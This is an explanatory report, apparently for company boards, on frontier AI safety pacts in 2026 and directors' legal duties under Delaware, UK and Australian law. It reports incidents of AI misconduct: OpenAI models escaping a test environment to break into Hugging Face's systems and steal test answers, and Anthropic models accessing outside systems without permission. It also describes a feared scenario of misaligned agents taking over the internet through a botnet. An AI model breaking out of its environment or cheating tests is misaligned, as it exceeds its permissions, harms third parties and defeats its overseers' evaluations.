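# Joining or declining an AI industry safety pact: the risks to a company and what its directors must understand

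## What would a company be joining?

An AI industry safety pact is an agreement among competing AI companies to accept common safety steps. It can range from a statement that several of them sign to a binding limit on how fast each may improve its models. The most important members would be the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, but during 2026 their employees, a group of state lawmakers and eventually several of the companies' leaders called for them to coordinate on both safety practices and how fast they develop AI.

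Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It is milder than a pause because training and technical progress would continue, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

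A chief executive runs a company from day to day and speaks for it. The board of directors, which the shareholders elect, appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves commitments big enough to change the company's course, and supervises how management carries them out. A chief executive can agree with a rival on social media without a board vote, but directors should decide whether to give outsiders permanent access to the company's research or promise to stop a training run on a condition that somebody else will judge. The public moves of 2026 nevertheless came almost entirely from executives and founders. Some of these boards also oversee far more than AI. A pact that covers Google DeepMind is a matter for the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, and one that covers xAI is a matter for SpaceX's.

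### The arrangements, from loosest to tightest

A shared statement is the least binding kind of pact. The signatories declare a common view, and nobody checks whether they act on it. A member gives up only the ability to claim later that it was unaware of the danger, though critics and regulators can quote the statement against it for years.

Shared measurement goes a little further. Companies exchange or publish figures on how quickly their models are improving, or on how much of their own research AI now carries out. Each company gives up some secrecy, because its rivals learn how far along it is. Each company also produces its own figures, so they only become a check once an outsider audits them. Sharing figures does not, by itself, require any company to act on a bad result.

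Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the teams would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He suggests METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as one candidate, and cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The member loses control over what outsiders find and when they find it. A company can bring in embedded evaluators without joining a pact, but the tighter arrangements depend on them because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they cannot check whether it is being kept.

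A company that joins a common standards body gives up the freedom to write its own safety rules. The body sets requirements for testing, incident reports and audits, and either tests its members itself or accredits the people who do. The AI companies' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes the AI version look somewhat stronger than it would be. US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A body that AI companies set up on their own would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision.

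Under an evaluation-triggered pause, work stops when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resumes when set conditions are met. A member gives up control of its schedule and cannot choose when a pause begins. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

OpenAI's existing policy shows why it matters who adjudicates. The company has pledged, on its own, to pause development if a model reaches "critical", the top tier of its risk scale, until it can build better controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that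 several outside experts believed the episode may have crossed the "critical" line, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. OpenAI said it had deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. Without an outside judge, the company that would bear the burden of a pause also decides whether the condition for it has been met.

A limit on the rate of progress restricts a company most, because it applies all the time, not only after a failed test. One common measure of progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best models can complete about half the time. Anthropic puts it at around 12 hours for its leading model of early 2026, and reports that it has been doubling roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven. At the current rate, it would reach 96 hours in a year. At the old rate, it would reach only about 39 hours in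 a year and would take 21 months to reach 96. Nobody has proposed holding progress to the old rate, but a company that accepted something like it would delay by nine months a product it could otherwise have sold within a year.

Compliance is also hardest to check here. A training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, as Anthropic points out, and whoever carries on while the others stop could take the lead. A cautious company would therefore want both of the tightest arrangements to include a participation threshold, a term that makes the pact binding only once enough named rivals have joined.

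### How the idea moved in 2026

Anthropic made a conditional offer in June. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May. It warned that AI might come to design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is in effect a demanding participation threshold, because several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The means of confirming this did not exist, so the offer did not require Anthropic to slow down at the time, though the company committed itself to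 research on building them. Its stated reason for not going first was that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

In July the idea spread across the industry. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body along the lines of FINRA instead of a new federal agency, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The Hugging Face break-in followed, and on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

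The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. A list of employees, even senior ones, does not commit their employers to anything.

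State lawmakers asked for much more. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, dated 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signatories had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it independently. They did not present it as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could. The one-page statement leaves all substantive terms to the companies. It sets no trigger or rate, names no verifier, and does not address the competition law that such a negotiation might break.

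Nine days later Amodei published his essay, shortly after a researcher at his company had resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable AI agents, as badly aligned as the ones in that incident, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

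His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, and he asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, he thinks the easiest deal would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

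Amodei himself sees a limit to the second step, arguing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Beyond that point, projects not bound by the pace limit would pull ahead. A pace limit among American companies therefore uses up some of that lead, and the limit's value depends on an estimate of how long the lead is.

The endorsements came within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m. Hassabis responded more cautiously, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. That night David Sacks, a former Trump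 administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for government. He wrote that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

Most of what the executives posted that day was only a shared statement. The exception was embedded evaluators, which Altman called a great idea and said OpenAI would adopt too. According to ABC News, he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

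### The planned standards authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies intend to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

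The White House had earlier considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. The effort stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry first.

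The authority would support third-party testing of models before release, set qualifications for independent auditors, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into definite practices. Whether it should test models itself is still in dispute. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work, but part of the working group thinks the centre has too few resources to do it.

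For a company outside the founding three, the open questions about membership matter more than the list of tasks. 李 reports that the authority would decide which models need evaluation, that the founders have not settled how companies join, and that they do not expect Meta or most developers of open-source models to fall within the first round. If those companies' models later reach the threshold, the standards could cover them too. A company that stays away may therefore become subject to rules it had no part in writing. Some in the industry fear this and expect the body to become a barrier to entry. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older safety association that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, was concerned instead that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

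### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a short document at the White House. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Press accounts disagree on the document's title. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which quotes the text at length, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

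Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
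3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors", which oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

Only the last step is addressed to directors, and it gives a named group of them the ongoing job of receiving the warnings.

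The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) quotes them as adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The accord sets no penalty for failing to take any of the four steps, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". He also floated a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

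None of the accord's four steps limits how fast a company may develop its models or obliges it to stop when a test goes badly, and the regular meetings are for standards and best practices. This gap is striking because the summit came seventeen days after Amodei's essay. He seemed to acknowledge the gap on the day of the summit, when he told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". On the scale above, the accord sits between a shared statement and embedded evaluators. It calls for outside auditors, but the wording ("partner with") appears to leave the choice of auditor to the company, and the reports go to the company's own directors. The accord may also change little for some signatories, since the Associated Press found that the companies already took some of the steps in some form or had already promised to.

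### The position in December 2026

The table sets out where each company stands. A dash means that press accounts name no commitment by that company.

| Company | Response to Amodei's essay | Embedded evaluators | Planned standards authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its author | Committed | Founder | Signed |
| OpenAI | Endorsed | Said it will follow | Founder | Signed |
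| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | – | Founder | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk endorsed | – | – | Signed |
| Meta | – | – | Not expected in the first round | Signed |
| Nvidia (chipmaker) | – | – | – | Signed |

All six companies signed the accord, which carries no penalties. Three of them are planning the standards authority, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they will take in embedded evaluators. No limit on pace among frontier developers, signed or otherwise, had become public by early December. Anthropic had asked for such a limit but had not slowed down, according to one outside estimate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This breaks no promise, because Amodei had made a general slowdown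 depend on coordination, but it suggests that a board can't rely on a rival's endorsement of pacing to predict what that rival will do.

Governments continue to call for cooperation. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl), a diplomatic statement of 10 November 2026, starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

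Measurement is the furthest that two rivals have got on the speed of AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a set of metrics that Anthropic proposed in September. By 8 December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, according to *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (Euronews, 2026). They agree, then, that companies should measure the speed of progress and share the results with each other, but they disagree on how to measure it and on when the result should make anyone slow down.

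The two disagreements are one, as figures from Anthropic's June essay show. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could have without it, and Anthropic thought the truth was somewhat lower. The baselines differ, but both are attempts to measure the same acceleration. If a pact required its members to slow down once AI had made their work five times faster, Anthropic would already have to slow down under the first measure but not under the second.

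## What must directors know before they decide?

Company law requires directors voting on a pact with such a trigger to find out which measure of acceleration it uses. Most of the rules in this section come from Delaware, whose law governs the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet. SpaceX's directors would decide for xAI, and Texas law applies to them because SpaceX moved its incorporation there in 2024.

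### The duty of care

The leading case on uninformed directors is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, negotiated its sale at $55 a share, almost 50% above the last market price, before his board heard of it. He called the directors together at a day's notice and spoke for 20 minutes. They had no valuation study and had not seen the merger agreement, but they approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. Their experience, and a price that may well have been good, did not make up for how little they knew when they voted.

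Directors who decide without informing themselves can lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless shareholders rebut that presumption by proving gross negligence, bad faith or a conflict of interest, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule protects a decision to stay out of a pact as much as a decision to join one, but it does not protect a board that never discusses the invitation, because that board has made no decision.

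Directors must consider all the material information reasonably available to them. For a safety pact, that would include the terms, especially what triggers a pause, who adjudicates, and how a member can leave. They would also want the company's safety test results, an estimate of what a delay would cost, and a competition lawyer's opinion. The public proposals of September 2026 contained few of these terms. A board could have endorsed their aim but could hardly have made an informed decision to be bound by them.

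Section 141(e) of the state's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care, for matters they reasonably believe are within those people's competence. A director can therefore rely on the head of safety about what a model did in testing, but not about whether a pact breaks competition law. The Trans Union directors tried this defence, but it failed because Van Gorkom, whose talk they had relied on, did not know the terms of the agreement either.

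The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986 Delaware added section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter remove directors' liability to pay damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies adopted such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law, and a court can still block a careless transaction before it closes. Directors still ought to inform themselves thoroughly, but shareholders usually can't recover damages from them if they don't. Even the Trans Union directors paid little of their own money. Insurance covered about $10 million of the $23.5 million settlement, and the buyer paid most of the rest.

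The chief executive has less protection than the directors. Since 2022 a charter has been able to shield senior officers too, but not from claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A chief executive who recklessly commits the company to a pact could owe it damages even if the directors who approved the pact owe nothing.

### The duty of oversight

Directors must also watch over the company between decisions. This duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote when approving the shareholders' settlement that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a board can fail in this duty by having no reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one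 it has.

Directors are liable for either failure only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty. Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out in a guide for companies adopting AI that the charter clauses protecting directors from damages for carelessness do not cover disloyalty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved a board that had no system for monitoring safety. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it had to recall everything and stop production. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants for years, but the board's minutes didn't show that management had reported them to the board. The company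 argued that it had followed the food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the claim against the directors proceed, because a company can comply with routine rules without its directors monitoring safety.

Boeing's directors have faced the same claim twice, before the same judge, with opposite results. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Meson, the board at the time had no committee responsible for safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the first crash. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim proceed in September 2021. The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a board safety committee and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

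In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Shareholders sued again, but this time they lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, recounts that the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and that directors had discussed safety at every board meeting. In 95 pages of allegations, the shareholders quoted the board's own papers and treated nearly every report of a manufacturing problem as a red flag.

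Zurn rejected almost all of these for one of three reasons. Some reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. In other cases the board had not seen the important detail. For example, it knew that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that the board knew the notices were about missing records of removed parts. Other warnings, such as those about debris left inside aircraft, were unrelated to the accident. A red flag has to be clear enough that ignoring it implies conscious neglect, and it has to resemble what later went wrong.

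The standard is generous to directors. Boeing's directors received a report that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, at a steady rate from 2021 to 2023, and that two years of remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn considered this a yellow flag because management was working on the problem. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises boards to assign clear responsibility for their most important risks, have a process for passing problems upwards, and record how they responded.

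### Is AI safety mission-critical?

Courts call a risk mission-critical when it is so central to the business that directors must monitor it themselves rather than leave it to management's discretion. AI safety at Anthropic or OpenAI looks like a straightforward case. Both companies depend on their models roughly as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and a serious accident could halt their sales. Meson's examples are money-laundering checks at a bank and content moderation at a social media company, and a frontier developer's control over its own models seems at least as central. Anthropic itself warned investors in its share prospectus that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

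The argument is slightly weaker for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which have other large businesses. But Boeing also builds military aircraft and satellites, and in 2021 a Delaware court still let shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee airplane safety.

A more serious difficulty is that Delaware courts distinguish between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not let the company break the law, but courts let them decide how much commercial risk to take. Zurn relies on a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. No law required particular safeguards, so the judge treated how much effort to spend on preventing such crimes as a business matter. He noted that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which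 one might.

AI safety involves both legal and business risks. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the developer may have broken the law. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-crime statute, and that the plaintiffs say the model's autonomy is no defence. The state laws on frontier AI add further duties. But no law limits how fast a company may improve its models, so pacing is mostly a business risk.

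Boeing's production schedule is the closest parallel. The shareholders claimed the board had approved targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn replied that monthly production goals are business decisions, and noted that management had moved its target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023 when problems arose. By the same logic, a board could refuse a pacing pact and keep an ambitious training schedule without much fear of liability. It would face a serious risk of liability if its staff had told it that the company could meet the schedule only by skipping legally required tests.

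All of this is a prediction, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, an undated article by lawyers at Akerman, also found no final decision. Zurn's ruling came in August, but it concerns aircraft. A suit in a California federal court accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. That suit is about copyright, biometric data and misleading the public, so even a win for the shareholders would settle little about dangerous models.

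### When the pact itself may be illegal

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets people form a company for "any lawful business", and directors cannot choose to make it break the law. The standard example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose West Virginia mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 people. Shareholders alleged that a chief executive who dominated the board had knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. The court found it plausible that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. Directors cannot defend such conduct by showing that the profits exceeded the fines.

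The same rule applies to a company that breaks the law for a good cause. A pact in which rivals agree to slow down may breach competition law, which the next section covers. If a board signs a pact after competition lawyers have told it plainly that the pact is illegal, its directors are knowingly breaking the law, even if they sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. *Massey* concerned lawbreaking for profit, but Zurn quotes a broader passage from an earlier case, under which directors lack discretion "to consciously cause the corporation to act unlawfully", whatever the motive.

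Doubting that a pact is lawful is different from knowing that it is unlawful. Zurn also writes that courts do not infer bad faith in hindsight when a director assessed a legal risk and honestly believed that the company was acting lawfully. A board can therefore join a pact whose legality is uncertain, provided that it has taken advice and believes the pact is lawful. It can also ask for changes that reduce the legal risk. A board that avoids seeking advice because it fears the answer is in a much worse position. A board also cannot treat its chief executive's confidence as legal advice. Altman, for example, has remarked that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

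### Can an outsider order a pause?

Section 141(a) of Delaware's statute puts the management of a company under the direction of its board. A clause that requires a pause after certain evaluation results seems to conflict with this, because an outside evaluator could halt the company's most important project against the directors' wishes. Whether a board may agree to it depends on how the clause works.

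Ordinary contracts often limit what a board can do later. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder challenged a contract that entitled the chief executive to a large payout, about $20 million by the shareholder's estimate, if the executive decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. The shareholder argued that directors would be too afraid of the cost to do their job. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a board does not surrender its authority just by making a decision that leaves it less free later. For example, a company that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. But the court accepted that a contract could be so expensive to escape that in practice it stopped the board from doing its job.

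The main modern case concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Its founder, Ken Moelis, had a contract that required the board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, covering nearly everything it could do. The trial judge struck down most of the contract. Under *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a court must first decide whether a contract is a commercial deal or an arrangement for governing the company. A commercial deal, such as an exclusive supply contract or a bank loan, restricts what directors can do but does not replace them. Ken Moelis's contract was a governance arrangement because it was not attached to any commercial transaction, bound the board more than the company, and gave the directors no way to end it. A governance arrangement is invalid when it takes away the directors' own judgment "in a very substantial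 way".

A safety pact between rivals looks more like a commercial contract, because each company gives up some freedom in return for the others doing the same. Its details could still make it less like one. If the contract names a test and the evaluator only reports whether the model failed it, the board has decided in advance what will happen, much as it does when it accepts a loan that falls due if the company's debts pass a certain level. If the evaluator can instead stop any work it considers unsafe, it is making management decisions. Laster quotes an old line that "the power to review is the power to decide", and for a company whose main business is training models, a general power to stop training would be very large.

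Directors also need to know how easily the company can leave the pact. A pact it can leave at any time is the safest legally, but rivals would have little reason to rely on it. A fixed notice period with a moderate penalty would be a sensible compromise, since the penalty in *Grimes* did not invalidate the contract. It is unclear how large a penalty the courts would accept for a frontier developer.

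Delaware's legislature responded to *Moelis* in 2024 with section 122(18), which lets a company agree to seek outsiders' consent before it acts, despite section 141(a). But this covers only contracts with current or future stockholders "in its or their capacity as such", so rival AI companies and evaluators would not normally qualify. Section 122(11) fits better, since it allows a company to join an arrangement with others even if that involves sharing or delegating control. Unlike section 122(18), however, it does not begin by setting section 141(a) aside. Under section 122(5), an appointment that lets an agent act for the company remains subject to section 141(a) where that section applies. A company therefore has the power to join a pact with an outside adjudicator, but its directors could still give away too much of their authority.

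The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Nearly ten years had passed since the company signed the contract. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid (Debevoise, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*). Delay could defeat the claim because the terms were at worst voidable (open to challenge), not void from the start. That depended on whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same thing (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*). It did, because it could have put most of the terms in its charter.

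A shareholder could challenge a new AI pact the week after signing, so the company could not argue that the challenge came too late. The safest place for a strong pause clause may therefore be the company's charter, where section 141(a) expressly allows exceptions. Amending the charter normally requires a shareholder vote, which is slow but would give the pause more legitimacy.

### What the White House accord adds to directors' knowledge

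Each of the accord's six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so the committees may have little to discuss at their first meetings. Once the reports arrive, directors will have written safety findings from someone outside management.

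A board with an active committee and regular audits has clearly tried to set up a reporting system, so the complaint that succeeded against Blue Bell would fail. But it becomes easier to claim that the directors ignored a warning, because they can no longer say that nobody told them. An auditor might report in March, for example, that models in a company's test environment can reach the open internet. If the committee notes the report but does nothing, and in June a model gets out and damages a hospital's systems, the shareholders would have most of what Boeing's shareholders lacked, because the warning was specific, reached the board and closely resembled what happened.

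Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission from a test environment, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed test incidents too. Directors of those companies would struggle to call a repeat unforeseeable. Executives can also fail to pass warnings on to the board. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company ignored them. Officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, as Meson explains, but an executive's knowledge does not show that the directors knew. An auditor who reports directly to a board committee gives directors this information without relying on executives to pass it on.

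Courts presume that directors responded to a warning in good faith, and directors are not normally liable if their attempt to fix the problem fails. A committee that asks for a remedy, sets a date and follows up has done most of what the law requires, even if the remedy turns out to be poor.

Boeing's directors benefited from having seen only general references to the regulator's notices, so a cautious lawyer might prefer vague audit reports. Zurn also worried that courts could come to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty rather than good practice. Her ruling reduces that danger for boards that ask for detail, but a vague report is still safer for a director who does not intend to act on it. It is worse for everyone else, because an audit is meant to find out what is wrong.

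### Britain and Australia

On paper, British law is stricter on directors than Delaware law. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, while having regard to long-term consequences, employees, the community and the company's reputation. Section 174 requires reasonable care, and the standard rises with a director's expertise, so a director who is an AI researcher has to use that knowledge. Unlike in Delaware, the company's constitution can't excuse negligence. British law is also clearer on pause clauses. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but they do not breach it by following an agreement that the company has properly entered into, even if the agreement restricts their later choices. They must still exercise care and judgment in approving it.

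Australia's leading case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), concerned directors who relied too heavily on others. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that wrongly classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and a major accounting firm had audited them. The Federal Court still held that the directors had breached their duty of care, because they knew about the debts and should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. Even so, the non-executive directors were neither fined nor banned.

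Meson writes that Delaware directors need not understand how a language model produces its answers, only whether the company has a sound process for supervising it. This is compatible with *Healey*, where the directors did not need to be accountants but had to read the document before them well enough to compare it with what they already knew. For an AI company, that document might be a safety audit. A director who knows that a model escaped in July should notice if a December report describes its test environment as fully isolated.

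### Two boards

Suppose a frontier developer is invited to join a pact under which certain evaluation results trigger a pause. Its directors read the draft and meet twice. They hear from the head of safety, an outside evaluator and a competition lawyer, and ask them how often the company's current models would trigger a pause. The directors decline because they find the trigger too vague and two important rivals have not joined. The business judgment rule should still protect that decision if the company later loses customers to a rival with a members-only safety label, or if an accident happens that a pause would have prevented.

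An informed decision to decline the pact would not protect directors who ignored what they learned while making it. If the head of safety told them that the company's test environment was leaking, they would have to act, whether or not the company was in a pact. If they didn't, the briefing that makes their refusal defensible would be the first thing shareholders quoted against them. Declining also gives up whatever monitoring the pact would have provided, so the directors need a reporting system of their own.

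At another company, the chief executive accepts the same invitation on social media on a Sunday. The directors hold a half-hour call on Monday. Nobody has the full text, and the general counsel says there may be a competition problem and she needs a week. The directors approve the pact anyway because backing out would look terrible. This is close to *Van Gorkom*, and good intentions would not restore the protection of the business judgment rule. A court might block the agreement. The directors would probably pay no damages for carelessness if their charter has the usual clause, but the chief executive might.

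The lawyer's warning makes the directors' position riskier. A shareholder could argue that they knew of a serious legal doubt and chose not to resolve it, which starts to look like bad faith. On these facts the claim would probably fail, because a doubt is not advice that the pact is illegal. If the lawyer later gave a clear opinion that it was illegal and the directors let the company carry on, the claim would be much stronger.

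The directors could easily have supported the announcement in public while making the company's signature conditional on the final text, the legal opinion and a participation threshold. The board was entitled to consider that the chief executive's post had made refusal embarrassing, but it still had to find out what it was agreeing to.

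## Can joining break competition law?

A general counsel reviewing a pact would spend most of the time on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements between competitors. The 1890 act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A shared statement or a common set of safety tests carries little risk under it. An agreement to pause or slow development might well be illegal, and the companies' good intentions would probably not make it legal.

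Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. A company accused over a safety pact would therefore argue that it never made an agreement, or that the agreement should be judged under the rule of reason.

### What counts as an agreement

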